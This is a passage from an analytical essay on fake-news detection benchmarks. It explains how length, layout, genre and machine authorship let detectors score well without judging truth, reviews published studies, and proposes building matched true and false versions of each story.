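| Web addresses | 0.019 | 0.199 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Capital letters | 140 | 154 |

The true articles are longer, but this explains only a small part of the difference in quotations. Per 1,000 tokens, true articles have about 20 pieces of quoted content and fakes have 4. Adjusting for length widens the small gap in capital letters, to 146 per 1,000 tokens in true articles and 211 in fakes.

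A large ratio between fakes and true articles doesn't necessarily make a feature a useful clue. Fakes average 0.199 web addresses each, ten times as many as true articles, so at most 20% of fakes contain one. The rule "a web address means fake" would therefore miss at least 80% of fakes and be right on at most 60% of a balanced collection.

Like length, a layout clue can indicate true news in one dataset and fake news in another. Fakes had less punctuation than true articles in Horne and Adalı's collections but more in *Automatic Detection of Fake News*. Horne and Adalı found more quotations in true stories, as did Jain and colleagues. In the corpus of Potthast and colleagues, however, quoted words make up under 3% of the average mainstream article and over 6% of the average hyperpartisan one. This compares publishers rather than true and false articles, but in a benchmark that took its true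 items from mainstream publishers, quotations would become a sign of fakery.

Some layout differences come from the collection process rather than the writers. A program that saves web pages may keep the image credits from one site and drop them from another. The agency tag that opens Reuters stories is a well-known leftover that identifies the source. Researchers can also remove clues without meaning to. Jain and colleagues deleted emoji before counting anything, so their figures can't show whether emoji separated the classes.

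Hashtags, emoji, datelines and credits probably matter most when a benchmark sets articles against posts, because each belongs mainly to one genre. Any one of them is missing from many items, but together they cover most of the collection. Suppose there are five such markers, each appears in 30% of the false posts independently of the others, and none appears in the true articles. The share of posts with at least one marker is

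1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83,

so the rule "any marker means false" is about 92% accurate on a balanced benchmark. Deleting all the hashtags leaves four markers and an accuracy of 88%. A builder who removes the most obvious clue may therefore change the score very little. Even removing all five would leave the difference in length, which was enough for 99% in the earlier example.

### News posts and personal posts

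Using posts for both classes does not guarantee that these clues disappear, because posts vary in genre. News organisations post headlines and summaries on the same platforms where residents complain about local problems. *Exploring Text Representations for Online Misinformation* (2024) notes that a post linking to an article may also appear with a snippet of the article's opening text. A benchmark made up entirely of posts could still set a newspaper's announcements against private individuals' rumours.

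Belanger's master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, *Rethinking Misinformation Detection* (2026), separated news-generated claims from user-generated ones. Its dataset has 516 of each, about health, politics and war. All come from the social networks Bluesky and Truth Social, except for 41 news-generated claims from fact-checking sites. Each kind has equal numbers of true and false claims in every subject, and no claim is longer than 300 characters.

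Belanger measured the error rates of six prompted language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and three smaller BERT-family models trained on part of the dataset.

| Detectors | Kind of claim | True claims labelled false | False claims labelled true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | News-generated | 26.6% | 23.8% |
| Prompted | User-generated | 32.0% | 27.0% |
| Trained | News-generated | 16.9% | 27.4% |
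| Trained | User-generated | 27.8% | 22.9% |

The prompted models wrongly flagged true claims and missed false ones more often on users' claims than on news claims. The trained models also wrongly flagged more of users' true claims (27.8%, compared with 16.9% of true news claims), but they missed more of the false news claims than of users' false claims. Belanger suggests that the trained models associated the wording of institutional journalism with credibility.

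If so, the models didn't learn this from a simple imbalance in the dataset, because half the claims of each kind were true. The bias could have come from the text they were originally trained on, or from finer patterns in the claims. It could also be partly chance. The test set contained only about 78 true claims of each kind, so the 11-point gap amounts to eight or nine claims per model. The pattern also varied by subject. On politics, the trained models were more accurate on user-generated claims (an estimated 81%) than on news-generated ones (an estimated 75%).

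The gap for the prompted models has other possible explanations. The prompts stated whether a claim was news-generated or user-generated, so the models may have reacted to that description as well as to the wording. The two halves of the dataset also contain different claims, some much harder than others. In Belanger's statistical model, the variance between claims was about 14 times the variance between language models. The users' claims may have been harder to judge, and ruling that out would require presenting the same claims in both registers.

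## When only the false items are machine-written

A benchmark builder can match length, tone and layout and still leave a shortcut. If every item is a 400-word news article with a dateline, but journalists wrote the true ones and a language model wrote the false ones, a detector can get every label right by telling machine prose from human prose.

Writer and truth can combine in four ways:

| Writer | True | False |
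|---|---|---|
| Person | A reporter's account of the Millbrook vote | A prankster's story about the hotel |
| Language model | An AI summary of the council minutes | A story about the hotel, written on request |

A typical benchmark of generated fakes contains only human-written true articles and machine-written false ones, so the rule "machine-written means false" is 100% accurate on it. If half of the fakes are human-written, the rule misses those but gets everything else right, so it is still 75% accurate. Its accuracy drops to 50% only if half of the true articles are machine-written as well.

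### How easily detectors recognise machine text

The shortcut matters only if detectors can tell machine-written text from human-written text, and they have been able to do so since at least 2019. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue the first 500 words of New York Times articles. They retrained the detector that came with Grover, a language model trained on news. Even when GPT-2 had added just one sentence, the detector was 95% accurate at telling these articles from entirely human-written ones of the same length.

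Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024), in *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, matched human and machine texts even more closely. They gave a model the first ten words of a CNN article, let it write the rest, and cut both versions to 500 characters, about the length of a long social media post. Two of their trained detectors caught 93% and 95% of the posts by Zephyr, a chat model whose output was not in the training data. Both used thresholds meant to flag about 5% of human-written posts.

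These detectors had also learned what CNN's writing looks like. They flagged 4% and 6% of human-written CNN texts as machine-written, but 32% and 40% of human-written BBC articles. Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that needs no training examples, flagged 5% of each. So a fake news detector that learned "human-written" from a single outlet might label another outlet's reporting machine-written, and therefore false.

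### Judging truth when a machine wrote both classes

To test whether a detector could judge truth as well, Schuster and colleagues kept the writer constant:

1. They gave Grover CNN articles and questions about them, and Grover wrote a one-sentence answer to each question.
2. Human readers threw out the nonsensical answers, 29% of the total, and labelled the rest true or false.
3. The researchers deleted the sentence that contained the real answer from each article.
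4. They retrained the detector to separate the true answers from the false ones.

The detector was 71% accurate, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Answer length accounted for some of the detector's accuracy. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so longer answers were more likely to be false, and a simple classifier given only the length was 56% accurate. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector was 62% accurate.

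A volunteer who did the same task without looking anything up got an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. Another volunteer, who could consult outside sources, got 0.84.

Schuster and colleagues then replaced Grover's true answers with human-written ones, and accuracy rose 12 points to 83%. The true answers now had a different writer from the false ones, which were no easier to refute than before. Some of the gain may also come from format, since the human answers were snippets copied from the articles.

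Another experiment almost entirely removed the difference in style. The researchers made New York Times articles false by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and inserting them in others. The detector was 53% accurate when an article had two such changes and 65% accurate when it had ten.

Grover is primitive by current standards, and a newer model might recognise many well-known falsehoods, though not one about last night's council vote.

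### Human-written fakes in the same test

In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) tested how detectors handled a mixture of human-written and machine-written fakes. They started from two existing collections, one of celebrity gossip and one of stories checked by PolitiFact. For each human-written fake, they gave ChatGPT the title and description and asked it to fabricate a new article. They also had ChatGPT paraphrase true articles.

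The result was GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++, which cover all four combinations. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, a companion paper, gives these counts:

| Articles | GossipCop++ | PolitiFact++ |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, true | 8,168 | 194 |
| Human-written, false | 4,084 | 97 |
| Machine-written, true | 4,169 | 132 |
| Machine-written, false | 4,084 | 97 |

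Su and colleagues first trained detectors without the machine-written true articles, using five pretrained language models in two sizes each. On GossipCop++, the detectors caught between 98% and almost 100% of machine-written fakes but only 56% to 78% of human-written ones. The gap was wider on PolitiFact++, where they caught at least 99% of machine-written fakes and 30% to 68% of human-written ones.

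The detectors also flagged many accurate articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. The RoBERTa-Large detector accepted only 24% of them on GossipCop++, and no detector accepted more than 58%.

Averaging RoBERTa-Large's accuracy on each kind of article shows what it would score on four different balanced benchmarks:

| True articles | False articles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Machine-written | 90.4% |
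| Human-written | Human-written | 79.4% |
| Machine-written | Machine-written | 62.1% |
| Machine-written | Human-written | 51.1% |

The top row is the typical benchmark of generated fakes, and it gives this detector its highest score by 11 points.

RoBERTa-Large did more than recognise machine text, though. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* points out that a detector that only recognised machine text would flag true and false machine-written articles equally often. RoBERTa-Large flagged 76% of the true ones and 99.9% of the false ones.

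The detectors still caught nearly all the ChatGPT fakes, even though these were more lifelike than fakes from a one-line prompt. On a measure of how closely two collections of text resemble each other, the ChatGPT fakes scored about 72%, compared with 3% or less for the one-line-prompt fakes. Length may have helped the detectors, since word count was among the many features that differed significantly between the human and machine fakes in GossipCop++.

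Su and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they gave simple classifiers only the features that did not distinguish machine fakes from human fakes. On GossipCop++, this lowered a logistic regression's accuracy from 96% to 87% on machine fakes and from 77% to 72% on human-written true articles, but raised it from 47% to 54% on human fakes.

The other remedy was to add the paraphrased true articles to the training data. On GossipCop++, RoBERTa-Large then classified 91% of paraphrased true articles as true, up from 24%, and detected 84% of human-written fakes, up from 78%. All ten detectors improved on both measures on that dataset. On PolitiFact++, the only decline was 3 points, for one detector on human-written fakes.

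The gain on human-written fakes may mean that the detectors learned better clues to falsehood, or only that they became more likely to call any human-written article false. Accuracy on human-written true articles would help decide between these explanations, but the before-and-after comparison does not report it. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* gives some support to the second explanation. When its training data contained all four kinds of article in equal numbers, accuracy was lowest on human-written true articles.

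### The training mix can reverse the bias

Detectors don't always learn a bias against machine text. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* varied the mix of GossipCop++ articles used to train RoBERTa-Large. In one mix, which reversed the usual arrangement, all the true articles were machine-written and all the fakes were human-written. The detector trained on it caught only 4.4% of machine-written fakes, apparently because it had learned to treat machine text as true.

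When the true articles included both human-written and machine-written text, the detector missed most fakes of the kind it had not been trained on. It caught 80% of human-written fakes and 20% of machine-written ones when trained only on human-written fakes. It caught 26% of human-written fakes when trained only on machine-written ones.

Training on human-written articles alone gave the most balanced results. That detector did almost as well on machine-written articles as on human-written ones. It still caught machine-written fakes more often than human-written fakes, so the training labels do not explain the whole bias.

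In the reversed arrangement, where the true training articles were all machine-written, replacing a third of the human-written fakes with machine-written ones raised the share of machine-written fakes caught from 4.4% to 98%. This result seems to contradict Schuster and colleagues, who had found truth hard to discern in machine-written articles. *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* suggests that truth may be easier to discern in machine-written articles than in human-written ones.

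The difference may come from the tasks the models were given. ChatGPT produced the true items by paraphrasing complete articles but fabricated the false ones from a title and a description, and these two tasks could leave different traces in the text. Grover answered every question under the same instructions, and people sorted the answers afterwards.

*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared neutral texts with requested misinformation from the same two models on the same five topics. The misinformation contained between 0.9 and 1.7 vague expressions per paragraph, such as "many residents" or "in recent months", while the neutral texts contained none. Even if a benchmark includes machine-written articles in both classes, a detector could therefore still recognise which prompt produced them.

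### Rewriting both classes in the same way

One way to avoid this problem is to put the true and false articles through the same process. *Cross-LLM Paraphrase Laundering* (June 2026) did this by "laundering" articles, or rewording them with chains of language models. It trained seven detectors on three datasets, then tested them in two ways without further training. The standard test compared laundered fakes with true articles left as humans wrote them. In the register-controlled test, the true articles went through the same chains as the fakes.

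On WELFake, ROC-AUC fell from about 99% in the standard test to about 62% in the register-controlled test, and the largest models came close to chance. The drop was small on IFND, a collection of Indian news, and near zero on GossipCop.

*Cross-LLM Paraphrase Laundering* says the detectors' scores fell on WELFake because they had been recognising AI writing style. They might also have been recognising the house style of the true articles' publishers, which laundering would also erase. Either way, the 99% score was a poor measure of how well the detectors judged truth, unless laundering garbled a great many claims.

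The result for GossipCop looks odd given the heavy bias that Su and colleagues found in detectors trained on GossipCop++, but the training data may explain the difference. Su and colleagues included machine-written fakes in the training data, which taught their detectors to associate machine text with falsehood. Detectors trained on GossipCop's original human-written articles would not have learned that link, and in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* such detectors treated human and machine text fairly evenly.

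### High scores across different prompts

Another June 2026 study shows how well a detector can do when only the false items are machine-written. In *Cross-Prompt Generalization in Detecting AI-Generated Fake News Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, Vera-Jimenez, Jaeger and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT rewrite false stories under three prompts. One asked for a neutral journalistic tone and similar length, another allowed a freer paraphrase, and the third asked for a tabloid style. They combined each set of rewrites with the same 500 true articles from PolitiFact.

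Their classifier was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. It used features such as word count, sentence length, punctuation, readability and the number of emotional words. The researchers trained it on fakes from one prompt and tested it on fakes from another. The ROC-AUC was between 0.988 and 1.000 for all six combinations.

This is good evidence that changing the prompt does not hide ChatGPT's writing from such a classifier. Because none of the true articles were machine-written, the result does not show whether the classifier can judge truth. Vera-Jimenez and colleagues say they do not test factual correctness, and they acknowledge that differences in style may explain the scores.

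The test may also have been easier than it looks. All three datasets shared the same true articles. The classifier was trained on one dataset and tested on another, and the description of the procedure doesn't mention holding out any articles. If none were held out, the classifier had already seen every true article in its test set.

Length could also help explain why the fakes had fewer emotional words and a more varied vocabulary, measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Both differences would be expected if the fakes were shorter than the true articles, because a short text repeats words less and contains fewer words of every kind.

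The fakes were also harder to read than the true articles, so length was not the only difference. Under the neutral prompt, the fakes scored 8.2 points below the dataset's average on the Flesch reading ease scale, where lower scores mean harder text. Half of the dataset was fake, so the gap between fakes and true articles was about 16 points.

### Are machine-written fakes easier or harder to catch?

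Su and colleagues found machine-written fakes easier to catch than human-written ones, but two studies from 2025 seem to say the opposite.

Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, had three language models paraphrase both the true and the false items in a collection about Covid-19. All 17 of their detectors did best on the original wording. For the detector based on BERT, an early pretrained language model, the results were:

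| Version of the items | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.930 |
| Paraphrased by GPT | 0.922 |
| Paraphrased by Llama | 0.902 |
| Paraphrased by Pegasus | 0.877 |

Das and Dodge conclude that detectors are worse at identifying fake news once it has been paraphrased, but their scores cover true items as well as false ones. Some of the decline could come from true items that the detectors flagged as fake after paraphrasing, the error Su and colleagues observed.

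Some paraphrases may also have changed the claims. Pegasus lowered the scores most, and its paraphrases were the least similar in meaning to the originals on an automatic measure. Das and Dodge suggest that changes in sentiment also lowered the scores, as does the conference version of their work, *The Role of Sentiment Shift*. In one example, a negative-sounding item about a hoax became helpful tips on avoiding false information, and the BERT detector no longer flagged it. Only about 7% of the GPT paraphrases showed large shifts in sentiment.

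Results on LIAR, which has six possible ratings, showed no consistent pattern. Most detectors had an F1 between 0.15 and 0.27 regardless of who or what wrote the text.

The other study, *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-4o to paraphrase every item in four Urdu datasets and gave each paraphrase the truth label of its original. A detector then had to choose between four labels: human true, human fake, machine true and machine fake. On Ax-to-Grind, a detector based on XLM-RoBERTa had an F1 of 0.83 for human fakes and 0.77 for machine fakes. Machine fakes had a lower F1 than human fakes in all four datasets.

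But this task also requires the detector to identify the writer. Labeling a machine fake "human fake" counts as an error, even though the item is fake. Ali and colleagues got better results by training separate detectors for the writer and for truth and combining their outputs. Accuracy rose from 75% to 77% on Ax-to-Grind and from 68% to 81% on Bend the Truth, the smallest dataset.

The studies conflict less than they seem to, because how easily a fake is caught depends on the true items it is tested alongside and on how the test counts errors. Machine-written fakes are easy to catch when the detector was trained on them alongside human-written true articles, because it can then treat machine style as a sign of falsehood. When the true items are machine-written too, machine style no longer helps, and the detector can separate the classes only by differences in content or in how the model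 produced the items. The Urdu scores for machine fakes are lower partly because the detectors had to get two answers right.

Including all four combinations did not remove the length gap in Ax-to-Grind, where GPT-4o's fakes are also about three times as long as its true items. Ali and colleagues trained their paired detectors on this dataset and tested them on two collections of longer articles. The detectors still separated human from machine text well, but they labelled most of the true articles fake. Ali and colleagues attribute the mislabelling to length, as Haroon did after a similar failure with Ax-to-Grind.

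### Generated items that are not false

All of this assumes that the generated fakes are actually false. Kanaan and colleagues checked, and theirs mostly were not.

They asked four models for misleading stories about recent events in areas such as elections, health and finance. The prompt in their main experiments directly requested a confident false narrative. One of the four, GPT-4o-mini, also judged whether each story would seem credible to an average reader and whether people would share it. It accepted 8,201 of the 10,794 stories. Two people audited a sample of 150 accepted stories:

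| Verdict | Stories |
|---|---|
| True | 114 |
| Unverifiable | 28 |
| Misleading | 8 |
| False | 0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the share of false stories runs from 0% to 2.5%. The auditors often disagreed about whether a story was true or unverifiable, but they agreed completely about which of the stories they both read were problematic. All eight misleading stories contained an invented statistic that came from the researchers' prompt.

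The selection process helps explain this result. GPT-4o-mini judged how believable a story seemed but never checked the facts, so a true story could pass as easily as a false one. Vague wording may also have contributed, because a claim about what "some experts" think is hard to prove false.

Other ways of generating fakes do better. In MANYFAKE, for example, 96% of the checked sample passed after filtering. The share of items that are actually false depends on the procedure, so each dataset needs its own check.

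Wrong labels limit what a detector can score by judging truth. Suppose half of a benchmark consists of true articles and half of generated items labelled false, and a share *v* of those generated items really is false. A detector that always judged truth correctly would have an accuracy of

½(1 + *v*).

If a benchmark used the stories that Kanaan and colleagues audited as its fakes, and we counted all the misleading and unverifiable ones as false, *v* would be 36/150, or 0.24. A perfect judge of truth would then score 62%, while a perfect detector of machine text would score 100%.

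Wrong labels can also make a good judgement look bad. Kanaan and colleagues had three models rate the credibility of items on a seven-point scale. The models rated genuine information only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than the generated stories. Two of the models also rated older claims that fact-checkers had found false, and they rated credible news about 2 points higher than those claims. Most of the generated stories were probably true, so the small gap doesn't show that the models were gullible.

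Machine-written true items need checking too. In Ali and colleagues' first batch of 10,083 Urdu paraphrases, 712 differed in length from the original by more than 20%. GPT-4o added information to 403 of these, asked for the article instead of paraphrasing it in another 209, and opened the remaining 100 with a remark such as "Certainly!" The researchers changed the prompts, and people checked the new versions. If the researchers had copied the original labels to the unchecked paraphrases, some items labelled true would have contained invented details, and the chatty openings would have shown that a machine wrote the text.

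## What it takes to match the formats of true and false items

A dataset has matched formats if its true and false items have the same distribution of length, tone, layout, genre and writer. In the earlier notation, P(*f*) = Q(*f*) for every format *f*, where *f* now includes who or what wrote the item, so TV is 0. No real dataset gets to exactly 0, so a dataset has to be judged by how close it comes to 0 and how its builder checked.

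### Equal averages, equal distributions and pairs

Builders often check only that the averages agree, which guarantees very little. Take six items:

| | Word counts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| True items | 190, 200, 210 | 200 |
| False items | 50, 60, 490 | 200 |

The rule "between 100 and 300 words means true" labels all six items correctly. A benchmark builder could create this problem by adding a few very long articles to a set of short false posts until the average lengths of true and false items match.

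Equal distributions are a stricter standard, because each length has to be as common among the true items as among the false ones. Even so, a builder who checks one feature at a time can miss a clue. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of these four kinds of item:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | Long | Short |
| Informal | Short | Long |

Half of the items in each class are long and half are formal, so neither length nor formality alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. A linear classifier can't learn this rule from the two features, but a small neural network can.

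The distributions of true and false items have to match for combinations of format features, and there are too many combinations to compare one by one. Five features with four levels each make 1,024 combinations, so a dataset of 2,000 items has about two items per combination.

Pairing each true item with a false one in exactly the same format avoids this problem, because all the combinations then match automatically. Pairs usually share a topic as well, but a shared topic doesn't guarantee a shared format. For example, the Celebrity dataset in *Automatic Detection of Fake News* has 100 pairs of true and false stories about celebrities from the web, and the true stories average 709 words while the false ones average 399.

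### Matching by throwing items away

A builder who already has a collection can match it by discarding items until each format is equally common in both classes. If the classes start out the same size, the share of each class that survives is

Σ min(P(*f*), Q(*f*)) = 1 − TV.

In the earlier example with a TV of 0.7, the builder keeps 30% of the items. If all the true items are articles and all the false ones are posts, the builder keeps none.

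Pairing by topic also leaves out most articles. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) searched ISOT for articles from flagged sites with a similarly worded Reuters counterpart published within five days. They sampled 5,000 articles from those sites and ended up with 413 pairs. Every true article still came from Reuters, so the publisher predicted the label.

### Four versions of every story

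The alternative is to write new items. The following procedure turns 500 source stories into 2,000 items:

1. Choose stories whose main facts someone can check, and reduce each one to a list of facts. For the Millbrook story, these might be the vote (6–3), the decision (close the footbridge until March), the reason (two corroded supports) and the source (the minutes).
2. Copy the list and alter one fact, for example by changing "March" to "September".
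3. Give both lists to the same writer, human or machine, with the same instructions. Ask for an article of 300 to 350 words and a post of 30 to 40 words from each list, and require the closing date in all four. Don't tell the writer which list is the altered one.
4. Divide the stories, not the items, into training, validation and test sets. With the usual proportions, that is 350, 50 and 100 stories.
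5. Have two readers who don't know the labels compare every version with the original facts. The true versions must contain nothing false, and the false versions must contain the altered fact without contradicting it elsewhere. If one version fails, rewrite it or drop all four.
6. Publish a table of the differences that remain.

The hotel story used earlier would be a poor choice for step 2 because it changes several details at once and is more dramatic than a repair. Replacing one month with another leaves the length, tone and layout unchanged.

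Step 4 matters because versions of a story share facts. If the builder split the 2,000 items at random, with 70% for training, about 70% of the test items would have a counterpart in the training set with the same facts in the other format. A detector could then label a test item false because it had memorized "closed until September" as false in training, without assessing the claim.

Step 5 removes some stories. If each version has a 96% chance of passing, the rate Wang and colleagues reached after filtering, and if failures are independent, all four versions pass for 0.96⁴ ≈ 85% of stories. That leaves about 425 of the 500 unless the builder rewrites the failures.

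The table in step 6 might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Average per item | True articles | False articles | True posts | False posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 324 | 322 | 35 | 35 |
| Standard deviation of words | 14 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Quotations | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exclamation marks | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Here the lengths match well, but the false articles have fewer quotations. The builder could specify the number of quotations in the instructions and regenerate the false articles. A table like this can't show clues that depend on combinations of features, so it is also useful to test for them with a classifier trained on surface features.

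This design also puts the same claims in both registers, which Belanger's dataset did not, so a researcher can compare how a detector classifies the true article and the true post about the same bridge.

### Hand-written fakes in FakeNewsAMT

FakeNewsAMT, the other dataset in *Automatic Detection of Fake News*, is an early attempt to pair true and false items with matching formats. It follows Rubin and colleagues' nine requirements for a fake news corpus, which include similar length, similar writing style and the same purpose for true and false items.

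The researchers collected 240 real news stories, 40 in each of six subjects, checked the facts and took a short excerpt from each. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write a false version of each excerpt. The workers had to keep the topic, length and names, imitate a journalistic style and avoid anything unrealistic. Each worker could submit only one fake, so that one person's writing habits couldn't shape all the fakes.

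The true and false stories were similar in length, averaging 139 and 132 words, with about five sentences in each. But journalists wrote all the true stories, and crowd workers wrote all the false ones. In one published pair, the fake changes the price of a Nintendo console from $299 to $99. It also contains the mistake "it's new Nintendo switch game console" and ends like an advertisement, urging readers to "rush out".

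A classifier that used only 26 measures of readability was 78% accurate on FakeNewsAMT. Two people who judged the same stories were 71% and 70% accurate. Readability has little to do with whether a detail such as the price of a console is correct, so the classifier was probably picking up the difference between professional and amateur writing.

On Celebrity, the same measures did no better than guessing, which is surprising because they include the number of characters and the true stories are 78% longer on average. A few very long stories may account for most of that gap. Anyone comparing averages would have picked the wrong dataset as the one with the readability clue.

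Pairs also have a use that doesn't depend on perfect matching. For *MisSpans*, Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2026) took the 240 crowdsourced pairs and 40 of the Celebrity pairs and had two language experts mark exactly which words in each fake were false. A language model is given the true story and must find those words in the fake. Recognising a fake by its style doesn't help, because every story to be marked is a fake. All 15 models tested had an F1 below 0.5.

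The experts' only reference was the true story, so a detail it doesn't mention counts as misinformation even if it is correct. Spelling and grammar mistakes also had their own label, as signs of an unreliable source. These mistakes are the kind of format clue that amateur writers leave.

### Machine-written versions that nearly match

Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025), in *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*, used a method similar to the one with fact lists above. A small Llama model extracted facts about Covid-19 vaccination from real articles and tweets, changed one fact, and then changed the text to fit. The researchers aimed to keep the style of the originals, and by their own measure the wording stayed similar, but the fake articles were shorter. The true items were the unchanged originals, so the true and fake items differed in both length and writer.

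Changing an existing text also left contradictions. One altered article says that marijuana improves young people's thinking, but the original warning about attention and memory still appears a few lines earlier. A detector could flag that article for the contradiction without checking which statement is right. This is a reason to write both versions from lists instead of altering a finished article.

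In *BharatGather* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about festivals, protests and other mass gatherings in India, one model wrote both a true and a false variant of each source record, but under different instructions. For the true variant, it had to keep every date exact and the tone neutral. For the false one, it applied two or three distortions from a list that included replacing dates with vague times and using slightly more emotional language. A detector could therefore learn to use vague dates as a sign that an item is false.

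A fine-tuned BERT detector was 96.1% accurate on BharatGather as a whole. The variants make up only 3,595 of the 14,646 records, so they alone can't explain the score. Many of the other records come from fact-checking articles, which Bramhecha and colleagues split into a viral claim, labelled false, and the fact-checker's finding, labelled true. Claims and findings differ in genre, which probably also helped the detector.

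The closest precedent for the four versions is in the SMeL Test, which measures whether language models give more weight to reliable sources than to unreliable ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman invented 600 government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could have learned the facts in training. They had GPT-4o write about each in the style of several sources, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction, always with the same key number, such as an agency's budget. A second copy of each document differs only in that number.

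A matched dataset could be built from these materials, but the SMeL Test deliberately ties style to accuracy. When two documents disagree, the original number is always in the reliable style and the altered one in the unreliable style. A fake news benchmark would also need the altered budget in the style of *Britannica* and the correct one in the style of a forum post.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) is a good example to follow for the final table. Becker and colleagues studied how false passages mislead language models that answer questions, using true passages and meaningless filler for comparison. The filler had exactly the same average length as the false passages. The true passages, written in the same eight styles, were within 10% of that length on one of the three question sets but 11% to 40% shorter on the other two.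 Becker and colleagues published these ratios and explained how the mismatch affected their main result. Longer passages went with slightly fewer errors, so the result, if anything, slightly understated the harm done by false passages.

### When rewriting makes true news false

One objection to rewriting true items is that the writer may introduce errors. Hu, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem*, took it seriously enough to leave their dataset unmatched. They wanted to know how news recommendation systems rank machine-written stories. Two language models produced fake news from GossipCop in three ways:

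- by paraphrasing a fake story;
- by rewriting it to be more convincing;
- by writing a new story from its title and some of its content.

Hu and colleagues used only the paraphrasing method for true news because the freer methods could change the content and checking the results would have been costly. They also thought people were unlikely to use the freer methods for true news.

Each model produced 14,248 true stories and 4,592 fakes of each of three types. A detector that could identify how a story was produced, but not whether it was true, could label the two freer types false and all paraphrases true. It would correctly label 23,432 of the 28,024 stories, or 84%.

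The mismatch also makes the ranking results harder to interpret. Before machine-written news entered one of the systems, true stories held 31% more of the top five places than fakes did. When Llama 3.1 had paraphrased both kinds of news, the lead fell to 14%. It disappeared when the fakes were the "more convincing" rewrites and the true stories were still plain paraphrases. The drop to 14% comes from a fair comparison, but the prompt may have caused the rest of the decline. True news rewritten to be more convincing might also have ranked higher.

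The researchers' own check suggests they could have gone further with true news. Three people compared a sample of 400 machine-written stories with their sources. Every paraphrase and every "more convincing" rewrite described the same event as its source, but 8% to 10% of the new stories did not. The check covered events and not every detail, so it may have missed smaller errors.

Errors do more damage in true items than in false ones, because a true story with a mistake becomes false but is still labelled true, while a fake with an extra mistake is still correctly labelled. Such wrong labels limit the score of a perfect judge of truth, as do fakes that aren't false. If 10% of the true items in a balanced benchmark are affected, a perfect judge scores 95%. I would rather have that limit than a shortcut that scores 84%, and checking the items can raise the limit.

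How often rewriting introduces errors depends heavily on the task. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools reporting questions about a collection of 300 documents. Overall, 30% of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. In most of these errors, the tools described sources in ways the documents didn't support or turned someone's opinion into a general statement, rather than inventing names or numbers. A reader who checks only names and numbers would miss them.

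Rewriting a single article under strict instructions seems much safer. For *MANTIS* (2026), language models rewrote true and false news in different styles. They had the same instruction to preserve the claims in both cases and did not see whether an article was labeled true or false. Two people checked 60 of the rewrites and agreed that 58 had kept the claims. With such a small sample, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 11%.

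Some builders add several types of machine-written news to the true class, which would otherwise lack it. *MegaFake* (2024) has true articles that a model polished and others that it summarised from pairs of related stories. This matches the formats of true and false items only if the fakes went through the same two processes.

### Traces of the alteration

Another objection is that a false version always carries some trace of how it was produced, as in FakeNewsAMT. Different instructions leave traces even when the writer is the same. Besides the vague expressions mentioned earlier, Kanaan and colleagues found that two models used shorter words when asked for misinformation than when asked for neutral text on the same topic. The difference was 0.2 to 1.1 letters per word and was statistically significant in nine of ten comparisons.

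Using identical instructions for true and false items, and not telling the writer which is which, should remove most such traces. But the altered facts remain, and people tend to make up surprising ones, so a detector could learn to label surprising facts as false.

For dates, amounts and other simple values, a builder can prevent this by swapping them between stories. For example, the Millbrook bridge and a bridge in another town trade reopening dates. Every date is then as common among the true items as among the false ones. Some swapped dates won't suit their new stories. September, for instance, is late for a bridge to reopen if it needs two new supports. A detector that uses such mismatches is at least using content, although an implausible claim can be true.

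### Matched sets and real feeds

Matched datasets are also unrealistic, because true and false items in circulation differ in format. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) analysed expert-labelled WhatsApp messages about vaccines. The misinformation averaged 40 words, compared with 22 for the other messages, and had many more exclamation and question marks.

Benchmarks should report two scores, one on the matched set and one on a natural mix of items, because the two can rank detectors differently. For example, the hypothetical detector from earlier, which follows format on 90% of items, could be compared with one that ignores format and is right 75% of the time, on a platform where format agrees with the truth for 90% of items.

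| Detector | Matched set | Natural mix |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows format | 51% | 87% |
| Judges content only | 75% | 75% |

The format detector makes fewer mistakes on that platform, but the content detector is much better at judging the claims. Averaging the two columns would hide both facts.

A builder could estimate the natural-mix score by weighting the results for the four versions, but this would correct only the proportions. The posts would still be written from a list of facts. Real items are better for this score because generated fakes can differ from circulating ones in ways nobody planned.

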